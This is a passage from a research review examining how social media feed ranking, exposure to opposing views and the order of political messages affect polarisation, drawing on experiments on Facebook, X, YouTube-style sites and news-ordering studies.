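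This is strong evidence about one kind of change, but that change added less political content than readers might assume from the table. Participants with the changed feed saw roughly 16 more posts a day from sources on the other side. These included non-political posts, such as friends' holiday updates, and only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. If the same share applied to the additional posts, about one of them a day was political.

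In a second experiment on the same dates, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with ones that put the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). People with the chronological feed saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. On Facebook, they also saw more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Over three months, neither ideological nor affective polarisation changed significantly.

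The ranked feed in that comparison differed from Facebook's usual one because Meta made 63 emergency changes to it around the election, mainly to limit false claims of voter fraud (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*). Using separate Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during this period. Guess and colleagues had reported that such content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the emergency changes may explain much of that difference.

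The reanalysis by Bagchi and colleagues means that the experiment compared a chronological feed with a ranked one that emergency changes had made unusually cautious. The reanalysis did not measure polarisation, and it does not show that Facebook's usual feed polarises people. In the trial that reduced like-minded content, both groups had a ranked feed, so the emergency changes probably affected them more equally.

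Experiments with video recommendations have found similarly small effects. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a website they built to look like YouTube. In three of them, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each new video from four recommendations. For some participants, two of the four took the opposite side from the video they had just watched, and for the others only one did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

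With the more one-sided recommendations, the share of liberal videos that people chose was 6 percentage points higher among liberals and 12 points lower among conservatives. But their opinions on the issue, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, mostly did not change. The experiments could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04. A difference of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

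The two exceptions both came from one of the minimum-wage studies. One-sided recommendations left conservatives 0.03 more conservative than balanced ones did, and left moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative. Both groups moved towards the side they saw more of, which suggests weak attraction rather than repulsion. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer trial with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which prompts led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

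### Why the results differ

The trials differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why only one found a backlash.

| Trial | Source of the opposing content | Did people choose it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2017 | Mostly political figures and organisations | They chose to follow an account, for payment, without knowing its content | Republicans became more conservative |
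| Facebook subscriptions, 2018 | News outlets | Yes | Feelings improved slightly, opinions did not change |
| Less like-minded content on Facebook, 2020 | Friends, pages and groups, mostly not about politics | No | No measurable change |
| YouTube-style site, 2021–22 | Videos about one issue | Partly, from four recommendations | Almost no change |
| News added to three platforms, 2024–25 | Credible news outlets | No | Feelings improved |

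Levy suggests that people may find opposing politicians and commentators more upsetting than opposing news outlets. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* also notes this difference between the Twitter and Facebook trials. The results from the news added in 2024 are also consistent with this idea. But only the Twitter trial relied mainly on political figures, and it also used a different platform from the others and paid people to read.

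Tone could matter as much as source. A party leader's post is more likely to mock the other side than a news report is, and none of these trials separates tone from source. The changed Facebook feed in 2020 reduced uncivil posts only slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) provides better evidence, from a trial on X in which moving hostile posts down the feed improved feelings about the other party.

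Whether people choose the exposure affects who receives it. A conservative who gets angry at MSNBC would probably not subscribe to it in Levy's trial, but he might keep reading a liberal Twitter account if he were paid to. Levy's results therefore apply best to an optional feature, and the Twitter results may apply better to people reading things they would normally avoid. Choice cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the extension in the 2024 trial inserted news without asking people to pick the outlets, and affective polarisation still fell.

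The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. The Twitter result concerns issue positions, while the improvements in the Facebook and 2024 trials concern feelings. Levy measured both and found a change only in feelings, possibly because people came to understand the other party's reasons without finding them convincing. The largest effect was on how hard people found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy found no strong evidence that feelings changed because people had learned new facts or had come to see the other party as less extreme.

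The Groningen laboratory experiments found almost the opposite: opinions moved closer, but liking fell. A student who sees one stranger's opinion can judge him by little except the disagreement, while someone who follows a news outlet for two months also sees its reporting and arguments. Both results may therefore be right, and neither gives a platform reason to expect that changing one kind of polarisation will change the other.

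People's starting views might also explain some of the variation. In Levy's trial, the effect seemed stronger among people who were initially less polarised, as social judgement theory would predict, but the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10% level). In the YouTube-style experiments, the side taken by the opening video affected moderates' opinions, sometimes by two or three times the smallest recommendation effect the studies could detect. Liberals and conservatives did not see an opening video from the other side, so the experiments could not test whether they would have reacted differently from moderates. The large Facebook trial found no differences by ideology or extremity.

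The amount of exposure explains less than one might expect. Using data from participants who let the study record their feeds, Levy estimated that raising the share of opposing news by one standard deviation reduces affective polarisation by 0.13 standard deviations. In the 2020 Facebook trial, the share of content from the other side rose by 0.43 standard deviations. If the two measures of exposure were equivalent, affective polarisation should have fallen by about 0.06 standard deviations, and the trial was large enough to detect a fall of that size.

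Levy's measure of exposure counts posts from partisan news outlets, while the 2020 trial's measure counts everything from people and pages on the other side. For a liberal user, a conservative relative's dog photographs would count only in the trial. This suggests that platforms cannot expect much from showing people more of the other side's ordinary posts. It also makes the 2020 result weak evidence about what a large increase in opposing political content would do. Levy roughly calculates that a feed with equal shares of news from each side would shrink the thermometer gap by almost 4 degrees, assuming people kept using the feed.

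Such a feed would also require a different ranking system. People invited to subscribe to opposing outlets saw about half as many additional posts as people invited to subscribe to like-minded ones. The biggest reason was that Facebook showed them fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had chosen, though they also subscribed to fewer outlets and used Facebook slightly less. This is evidence that feeds play more than a minor part in separating people, at least for users who have chosen to hear from both sides. The filtering may not have been deliberate, since a system that predicts clicks would show fewer posts from any outlet whose posts a user tends to skip.

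### What trials on individuals leave out

Seeing more of the other side did not repel most people in these trials, and it may have slightly improved their feelings towards it. The results were fairly consistent over the periods the trials covered. But the trials changed the feeds of individuals, so the results may not hold if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

The 2020 trial involved about one in 10,000 of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users, so nearly all of a participant's friends kept their usual feeds, held the same views and posted the same things. If Facebook had changed every feed, users might also have heard from friends who had read something different. In Levy's trial, people invited to follow opposing outlets shared about twice as many posts from those outlets as the control group did, and so passed them on to friends whom nobody surveyed. This is one form of the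 spillover between users that Pappalardo and colleagues warn about.

Keijzer and Mäs (2022), in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization*, separate the processes involved into three levels:

- **Individual:** how a person reacts to a message, and what she chooses to say.
- **Local:** who sees whose messages, for example whether a post goes to one friend or to all of a user's followers.
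- **Global:** the structure of the whole network, and how content spreads through it.

The trials mainly measure how individuals react, and a small effect on individuals could still lead to a large change across a network. Keijzer and Mäs compare a network to water, which changes little when it warms by one degree unless it was already at 99°C. In some models, a slight increase in homophily can likewise push a population into polarisation. The way people send messages can also matter. In a well-known model of how culture spreads, sending one message to all of one's followers at once leads to more isolated groups than sending it to each of them in turn.

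This is a good reason not to treat a small effect on individuals as proof that feeds are harmless, but it is not evidence that they are harmful. Nobody has shown that a real platform is close to such a tipping point, and the argument that a small effect might grow could be made against any trial's findings. Keijzer and Mäs suggest putting measured reactions into simulations of whole networks, as the Dutch study of Facebook posts did on a small scale.

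Trials on individuals also hold constant what other people write. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson (2026) argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what anyone can see. Suppose a local councillor notices that her angry posts about a cycle lane get ten times as many replies as her careful ones. She will probably write more angry posts. A trial could then give some residents a calmer feed, but the posts in it would still have been written for the old ranking.

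In a commentary, Clementson uses this argument to explain how feeds could do serious damage even if trials find little short-term persuasion. The commentary doesn't measure the effect, so its size remains unknown. The argument also matters for gradual exposure, which needs a supply of intermediate views. If engagement ranking discourages people from writing moderate posts, a platform may need to change what it rewards before it has enough of them to show. Stray and colleagues expect that their changes would reduce polarisation further if platforms adopted them, partly because people would adjust what they post, but their trial could not test this prediction.

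The length of a trial also limits what it can show. Many participants in the 2020 experiments had used Facebook for years, and a few months with a different feed might not undo the effects of those years. Nyhan and colleagues add that reducing like-minded content may have a smaller effect than increasing it would. They chose to reduce it for ethical reasons, so their trial cannot show whether a more one-sided feed would have polarised people. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* describes a relevant experiment on X, which found effects that persisted after users went back to a chronological feed.

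Small effects could also add up. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that the 2020 experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation in the United States. It puts the effect of changing Facebook's ranking for a month and a half at less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a national rise of 1.1. An effect just below that limit, repeated every month and a half without fading, would produce the whole rise in about five years, so a short trial cannot rule out a large effect from long-term use. The assumption of no fading is extreme, because the effects of political messages often fade, and the Integrity Institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media is a major cause.

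### Amount and source, but not order

None of these experiments tests whether the order of exposure matters. The Twitter account picked its messages at random, and Facebook's ranking determined when Levy's participants saw posts from their new outlets. The other trials changed which posts or videos people were likely to see.

The chronological feed reordered the same pool of posts, but it did not test order alone, because people read only part of their feed and so saw different posts too. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing order in their fourth experiment, which assigned people to a series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. They found no substantial effect on opinions, but the two series contained different videos, so order was not the only difference between them.

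Researchers could adapt the Twitter design to test whether order matters. The automated account reposted about 720 messages over a month. Researchers could choose all the messages in advance, sort them by distance from each follower's views, and show one group the closest messages first and another group the most distant first. They could use the weekly quizzes to check whether both groups kept reading, and a survey some months later to check whether any difference had lasted.

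## Experiments that change only the order

Sergaš, Tkalčič and Ferwerda gave all participants the same news articles about gun law and varied only the order (*Evaluating Depolarization-Oriented News Ranking Strategies Using LLM-Generated Articles*, 2026).

### Five articles in seven orders

The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write five articles of up to 500 words each, ranging from strong support for gun freedom (article 1) through neutral (article 3) to strong support for gun control (article 5). They recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Everyone read all five articles in one session and answered a comprehension question after each. The researchers dropped ten people who got more than one question wrong, which left 90.

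Before and after reading, participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (total gun freedom) to 100 (strict gun control). They also rated how open-minded, moderate and moral the advocates on each side were, and how comfortable they would feel having one as a relative, close friend or colleague.

The researchers put about 15% of participants in a baseline group, regardless of their views. They sorted the others by starting position and randomly assigned each person to one of two orders designed for that position. The "sandwich" orders placed opposing articles between agreeable ones, the alternating orders switched between sides, and the gradient orders ran from one end of the range to the other.

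| Order | Starting position of readers | Readers | Sequence of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline ("random") | Any | 12 | 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 |
| Sandwich | For gun freedom | 1 | 2, 5, 3, 4, 1 |
| Alternating | For gun freedom | 4 | 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 |
| Gradient towards control | Neutral | 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Gradient towards freedom | Neutral | 12 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Sandwich | For gun control | 29 | 4, 1, 3, 2, 5 |
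| Alternating | For gun control | 23 | 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 |

No order changed positions or feelings by a statistically significant amount, and none did better than the baseline. People whose positions moved were no more likely to change how they felt about the two sides.

Sergaš and colleagues say that failing to detect an effect does not show that ranking is ineffective, and they call the comparisons between orders exploratory. Several features of the study's design support this caution.

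### Orders that the study could not compare

Most of the comparisons with the baseline don't separate the effect of order from the effect of readers' existing opinions. Everyone who read the sandwich order in the group of 29 already supported gun control, while the baseline group could include people with any view. If supporters of gun control react differently to these articles, the two groups would differ even if order had no effect. That difference in reaction could also hide a real effect of order.

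The paper calls the baseline order random but lists only one sequence for it. If all 12 people read the articles in that sequence, the baseline was another fixed order. Moving article 5 from second place to fourth would make it identical to the alternating order for supporters of gun control.

Two comparisons avoid the confusion between order and opinion, because chance alone decided who read which order. One is between the sandwich and alternating orders among supporters of gun control, and the other is between the two gradients among neutral readers. (The same comparison among supporters of gun freedom involves only five people.)

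Neither comparison tests the gradual approach, which starts with the views closest to the reader's own. Under that approach, a supporter of gun control would read article 5 first and article 1 last, but only neutral readers got a gradient. Both gradients begin with one of the two articles furthest from a neutral reader's views, so the start is abrupt.

The groups in the table also add up to 88 rather than 90, and the paper does not account for the other two people. The size of the groups matters more, because one contained a single reader and its average cannot be tested statistically.

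### How many people a test of order needs

Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. The calculation starts with the standard error, which describes how much the difference between two groups' averages would vary by chance if the study were repeated. In standard deviations, for groups of n₁ and n₂ people, it is:

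SE = √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For the baseline group of 12 and the sandwich group of 29, this is 0.34. By the usual 5% standard, an observed difference counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 0.67 standard deviations here. But if the true difference were exactly 0.67, the observed one would fall short of the cut-off about half the time. To exceed it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

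smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.34 ≈ 0.96

A difference that large would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 83rd. Between the two gradients, which had 7 and 12 readers, the smallest detectable difference is larger, at 1.33 standard deviations. Between the two largest groups, it is 0.78.

Effects in feed studies are much smaller. In the Twitter trial that found a backlash, Republicans moved by about 0.11 standard deviations. If order had an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, a comparison of 12 people with 29 would detect it about 6% of the time, barely above its false-positive rate.

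Turning the formula round gives the number of people needed in each of two equal groups to detect a difference of d:

n = 2 × (2.8/d)²

An experiment would need about 1,570 people per order to detect an effect of d = 0.1, and more than 17,000 per order to detect d = 0.03, which is roughly the improvement in feelings that Levy found on Facebook.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because Sergaš and colleagues surveyed the same people twice and compared the changes in their answers, which usually vary less than the answers themselves. If the answers before and after had a correlation of 0.9, the study could have detected a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations of opinion, still four times the shift among Republicans on Twitter. With the same correlation, a new trial would need about 315 people per order to detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, and more if some people dropped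 out or if it compared many orders.

Trials of the necessary size are feasible. Two of the altered feeds that Stray and colleagues tested had 1,391 and 1,444 users. The trial that moved hostile posts up or down X feeds had 1,256 participants and shifted feelings towards the other party by just over 2 points out of 100, according to Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. That trial changed how much hostility people saw over ten days. Rearranging five articles in one sitting is probably a weaker treatment, so a test of it should be able to detect a smaller effect.

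### First and last impressions

Psychologists studied the order of arguments long before feeds existed. A primacy effect occurs when the first argument has more influence on a person's final opinion, and a recency effect when the last one does. Someone who weighed each argument only on its merits would show neither. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) notes that some studies report primacy and others recency, and that it is not completely clear what determines which one occurs.

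The best-known theory is the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In it, a person adjusts her belief after each new piece of evidence, starting from what she believed just before. In the form that Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, describe, the rule is:

Cₖ = Cₖ₋₁ + wₖ(sₖ − R)

Cₖ, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the strength of her belief after message k. The strength of the message is sₖ, which is positive if it supports the belief and negative if it opposes it. R is the point of comparison, often set at zero. The weight wₖ equals Cₖ₋₁ for an opposing message and 1 − Cₖ₋₁ for a supporting one.

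Because of the weight, the more strongly someone believes something, the more a negative message lowers her belief and the less a positive one raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) call this a contrast or surprise effect in *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*.

Suppose a reader is undecided about a fuel tax, at 0.5, and reads one article for it (+0.6) and one against it (−0.6).

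| Order | Belief after the first article | Belief after the second article |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The last article has more influence in both cases. The two final beliefs differ by 0.36, the product of the two strengths (0.6 × 0.6), wherever the reader starts. Stronger disagreement between the articles therefore means a larger order effect. If both articles support the tax, the order makes no difference. For example, articles of +0.6 and +0.2 take the reader from 0.5 to 0.84 in either order.

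Experiments have supported these predictions. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports significant recency effects when pieces of evidence conflicted, and larger ones when the evidence was further apart. The effects remained even after training to help participants understand the task.

Barnett and colleagues also found a recency effect, in a game with 723 participants. Two contestants each showed a judge one stick from a set of five. One contestant earned money if the judge decided the five sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other if the judge decided they averaged less. When the two sticks shown were equally strong evidence for opposite answers, they should have cancelled out, but participants gave more weight to the second.

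### What recency would mean for the gun articles

Suppose the two strongest articles in the gun-law study have a strength of 0.6, the two milder ones 0.3 and the neutral one zero. The belief-adjustment model then predicts that a neutral reader who follows the gradient towards gun control will end at 76 on the 100-point scale, and one who follows the opposite gradient will end at 24. Average shifts of 26 points in opposite directions would probably have been visible even in groups of 7 and 12 readers, and Sergaš and colleagues saw nothing like that. If the articles were only a sixth as strong, the two groups would end at about 51 and 49, and the difference would almost certainly have gone undetected.

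For supporters of gun control, the model predicts almost no difference between the sandwich and alternating orders, however strong the recency effect is. Article 5, the strongest for their own side, comes last in the sandwich order and second to last in the alternating order, followed only by the neutral article. In the model, a reader who starts at 80 ends at about 70 with the sandwich order and 71 with the alternating order. So the study's largest comparison, between groups of 29 and 23, was also one of the least likely to reveal a recency effect.

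If people are influenced most by what they read last, an order meant to bring the two sides together should end with an article from the other side. Engagement ranking may unintentionally have a similar effect, because any opposing posts tend to come later in the feed. Those posts would then have more influence than earlier ones, provided the user scrolls that far.

But a feed continues after five articles. In the fuel-tax example, three more articles with a strength of 0.6, for or against, shrink the gap between the two readers from 0.36 to about 0.02, so an effect of recency alone would not last.

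### When the first message wins

The belief-adjustment example assumes that a reader takes each new article at face value. Leonard Adelman studied Patriot air defence teams in a simulator at Fort Bliss, Texas, to see what happens when people can reinterpret new information. *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers* reports that experienced personnel could reach different conclusions when the same information came in a different order. The first information had more influence if they could explain away the most recent information; otherwise, the most recent had more influence.

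Political arguments are easy to explain away. A supporter of gun control who has just read two articles for her side might dismiss an opposing article as lobbying by gun manufacturers. An undecided reader has less reason to do so. This suggests that committed partisans would show primacy and undecided readers recency, so a single order might not suit both. However, this extrapolates to news readers from officers judging whether an aircraft on a radar screen is hostile, who have much less reason than partisans to defend an earlier opinion.

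*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* uses a mathematical model in which people tend to favour information that fits what they already believe. It finds that the last message still has more influence, except under repulsive influence. This result is about a model, but it shows that a plausible verbal argument that confirmation bias leads to primacy may fail when the steps are written out.

The stick game also suggests a risk in starting with a weak argument. Some participants who had seen a seven-inch stick became slightly more confident that the average was above five inches when the other contestant showed them a four-inch one. A four-inch stick is evidence for a shorter average, but if a contestant who wants to prove that the sticks are short can produce nothing shorter, the remaining sticks are probably longer. One way to include this in a belief-adjustment model is to raise R, which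 *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, the published version of the paper, describes as a minimum acceptable strength, so that supporting evidence below that minimum lowers belief.

A gradual feed could have the same problem if readers assume its first opposing article is the best the other side can offer. To avoid this, the feed would have to start with well-argued articles for moderate proposals. For example, an article supporting a 10% rise in the fuel tax can make a stronger case than one supporting doubling it.

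### Other recent tests of order

Some recent experiments vary the order of something other than viewpoints. In *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), people used a search results page and listened to an AI-generated podcast about a controversial topic, in either order. The researchers measured attitudes before, between and after the two.

Among people who heard the podcast first, supportive material improved attitudes toward the topic more than neutral material did during the first half (p = 0.04). Among those who saw the search page first, opposing material worsened attitudes more than neutral material did during the second half. Both shifts happened during the podcast, so they may be due to the medium rather than the order.

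*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the order of explanations from an AI system. Some participants saw an explanation based on a post's content before one based on social information, and others saw the reverse. The researchers also varied whether an accurate or an inaccurate explanation came first. Neither change had a substantial effect on whether participants revised their decisions. Judging whether a claim is true differs from taking a side on gun law, but here too, rearranging a short sequence changed little.

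Simulated debates show how an order effect can appear and then fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders in debates among three AI agents playing a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' attitudes leaned further right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first, and further left if the Democrat did. By the closing remarks, who had spoken first made little difference. These results are not evidence about people, but if people showed the same pattern, researchers who stopped after the first round could easily mistake it for a lasting effect.

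### Messages that arrive weeks apart

People have little time to forget within a single session. In 2010 the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published two experiments in which people received competing political messages either together or separated by days or weeks. Messages that arrived together tended to cancel out, but when time passed between them, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier message had faded. However, people who thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the opinion they had formed.

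Forgetting produces recency in a different way from the belief-adjustment model. Suppose an article in favour of a fuel tax raises a reader's support by 10 points, an article against it lowers her support by 10, and each effect halves every week. If she reads both on the same day, the effects cancel. If she reads the article against the tax three weeks after the one in favour, only 1.25 points of the first effect remain, and she ends up 8.75 points less favourable than she began. After another three weeks, the drop has shrunk to about 1.1 points.

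If users gradually forget what they read, the order of posts would have little lasting effect in a feed that mixes both sides every day. Order would matter more in a programme with phases, such as a month of agreeable news followed by a month of opposing news. Most users would end the programme closer to the views in the second month, and then drift back. A survey on the last day could make the programme look successful even if the effect had disappeared a few months later. The temporary shift could still affect an election held in the week the programme ended.

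Users who form firm opinions early would respond differently. In *Counter-Framing Effects*, Chong and Druckman studied how the timing and repetition of a reply affect its success, again over time rather than in one sitting. They found that the best strategy depends on the audience, and that people motivated to form strong opinions from the first message tend to defend them against later ones. For these users, a month of agreeable news could make a later month of opposing news less effective. Starting with the opposing news might help if they had no firm opinion beforehand.

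Most adults already have an opinion on gun law, so the first article they read in an experiment is rarely the first they have read on the subject. The order of exposure is more likely to matter on a new issue, such as a tram line the city has just proposed. A trial could choose such an issue, spread the articles over several weeks, and randomly assign people with the same starting views to different orders.

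## Whether early exposure leaves lasting effects

Suppose a feed shows a user articles against a fuel tax in March and articles in favour of it in April. The order can affect her views in December only if something from March still influences her then. She might still hold an opinion she formed in March. Even if she has forgotten the articles, she might have followed or unfollowed accounts in March, which would change the posts she sees from then on. The recommender might also still use her clicks from March to predict what she will like.

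### The experiment on X's feed

The most detailed evidence comes from an experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active US users of X to keep for about seven weeks to either its default algorithmic feed or its chronological feed, which was limited to accounts they followed.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to X's algorithmic or chronological feed. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so there were four groups, two that kept their old feed and two that switched. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers worked without X's cooperation and surveyed opinions on policy and current events once, at the end.

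The table shows four of the outcomes. The policy column gives an average score for prioritising issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Each of the other columns gives the share of each group with that outcome.

| Feed before | Feed during | Republican policy priorities | Investigations into Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky view | Follows a conservative account |
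|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | Chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological | Algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
| Algorithmic | Chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| Algorithmic | Algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |

Turning the algorithm on moved opinions to the right by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. Conservative policy priorities rose by 0.11, the belief that the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable by 0.08, and pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine by 0.12. People also used X more. Turning the algorithm off changed the index by only 0.02 (p = 0.45).

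Neither switch had a detectable effect on a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarisation, and both estimates were below 0.005 standard deviations. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues shift faster than political identities, which may take more than a few weeks to change. Ideological polarisation on these issues may still have grown, because the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test reliably whether Republicans and Democrats moved further apart.

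To see what might have caused the shift, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was almost the same in both. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations than the chronological feed (11.3% versus 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%).

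People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of activists, but not more liberal ones. If they had returned to the chronological feed, the share of posts in their feed from conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched, because of these new follows. This estimate is imprecise, ranging from 2.6 to 15.5 points. People who turned the algorithm off followed much the same accounts as people who kept it.

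Gauthier and colleagues conclude that users find accounts through the algorithm and keep seeing them after it is turned off. They think this may also explain why the chronological feeds that Meta tested in 2020 did not change people's attitudes.

### Whether the asymmetry is an order effect

The asymmetry is probably not due to chance. The published estimates imply that turning the algorithm off changed the index by between −0.03 and +0.06 standard deviations. A complete reversal would have required a change of −0.12, far outside that range.

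The starting groups are a bigger problem, because participants had chosen their original feeds themselves. Those on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a degree and used X more for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. But they acknowledge that people who had chosen to turn the algorithm off might differ in other ways, such as wanting more control, and so might react differently when it came back.

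Nobody in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again, although Scimex's summary gives that impression. The study's conclusion that effects persist is an inference from two different groups, people who had just started using the algorithm and people who may have used it for years. The final survey took place as the seven weeks ended, so it cannot show how long the newcomers' opinions lasted.

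New follows also seem too rare to explain the whole shift in opinion. Switching to the algorithm raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by 3.7 percentage points, but raised anti-Zelensky views by 7.4 points. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have added more, and the posts in the algorithmic feed probably also had a direct effect.

Even if the effect does persist, order may not matter. The two middle rows of the table describe people who used both feeds, in opposite orders, and the two groups ended up within three percentage points of each other on each measure. The comparison is not randomised, and the groups spent different lengths of time on each feed, but the result is consistent with a spell on the algorithmic feed having the same permanent effect whenever it occurs. If so, the order in which people use the two feeds makes no difference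 to the outcome. Order would matter if, for example, users who spent their first months following news organisations were later less interested in activists.

A test would randomise the order in which new users get the two feeds. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) used this kind of design on X, with each participant spending a week on one feed and the next week on the other. The study measured the news in people's feeds and how they perceived it, but did not measure their politics, and a week leaves little time to form new ties. A longer version could run each feed for two months and survey opinions six months later.

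### How ties form and how long they last

People are selective about whom they connect with, even when no algorithm suggests connections. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) created eight automated accounts that looked like ordinary people, four supporting the Democrats and four the Republicans. The accounts followed 842 Twitter users, each randomly assigned to one account.

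Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that shared their party as one that supported the other party. The difference was 9.3 percentage points, which implies rates of roughly 14% and 5%. It was about the same for Democrats and Republicans and did not depend significantly on how strongly the account expressed its support. At these rates, a platform could introduce users to equal numbers of strangers from each party and still produce a one-sided network.

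The experiment was meant to reach 6,000 users over 14 days, but Twitter stopped the accounts from following more people after two days. It measured only whether users followed back, not whether their opinions changed. David Rand, one of the researchers, said it is unclear whether ties across party lines reduce polarisation at all (*How partisan politics leads to echo chambers on social media*, Technology Networks). Later field experiments by some of the same team suggest that networks also become one-sided because users block accounts from the other party (*Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter*).

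The first accounts a user follows can affect much of what she sees later. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, Chen, Pacheco and colleagues (2021) released politically neutral automated accounts on Twitter, each of which started by following a different news source. The political leaning of these first connections strongly affected the news and information the accounts later received. Accounts that started with conservative sources also ended up in denser communities. The study found no strong or consistent political bias in the news feed itself. Because the accounts were automated, the study could not measure how exposure affects opinion.

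Once people follow an account, they tend to keep following it. Gilbert, Budak and a colleague tracked about 900,000 followers of some 5,000 Twitter accounts that spread health misinformation. Only 0.52% of these follower ties ended each month. At that rate, 94% would last a year and 73% would last five years. Public corrections do not seem to make people unfollow faster. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) examined 3,516 posts on X that other users had fact-checked, and found that the corrections did not cause the posters to lose followers.

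Turning off a feed's algorithm leaves users' existing ties in place. In a simulation described in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed reduced reposting on average. It also spread users' attention more evenly, but only among accounts they had already reposted.

### Which effects fade

The clearest evidence of a lasting effect comes from field experiments on unfollowing accounts. *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two, with 494 and 1,133 people, in which researchers gave X users an incentive to unfollow highly partisan influencers. Feelings towards the other party improved by 23.5% compared with the control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. Participants were also more satisfied with their feeds.

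The X feed experiment, in which new ties to activists did not affect affective polarisation, does not necessarily contradict this. Its result is an average over everyone who switched feeds, and most of them did not start following a conservative account. In the unfollowing experiments, participants were asked to cut the ties most likely to cause hostility. Even a large effect on the few people in the X experiment who gained such a tie could disappear in the average.

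By contrast, the emotional effects of reordering a feed seem to fade. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* reports that moving hostile political posts down the feed on X reduced anger by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 while people were using the feed. Neither difference was significant in the survey after the experiment. Likewise, in the Twitter trial of gradual persuasion, the treatments no longer differed a month after the accounts went silent.

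One explanation is that an unfollowed account stays out of the feed after the trial ends, whereas a reordered feed goes back to normal. If so, interventions that change whom people follow would be more likely to have lasting effects. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because anger passes quickly anyway and the studies measured different things.

### How early clicks shape later recommendations

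Early exposure could also have a lasting effect through the recommender's data, even if the user's opinions and ties stay the same. For example, a simple recommender might start with one like recorded for each side of the fuel-tax debate. It picks the side of each new post at random, with probability proportional to that side's likes so far, and the user likes every post she sees.

If her first post supports the tax, the count becomes 2–1, and supporting posts will make up two-thirds of her feed on average from then on, compared with one-third if her first post opposes it. If she has already liked 50 posts from each side, one more supporting post changes the count from 51–51 to 52–51 and raises the expected share from 50% to 50.5%, so the same post shifts the share over 30 times as much when it comes first.

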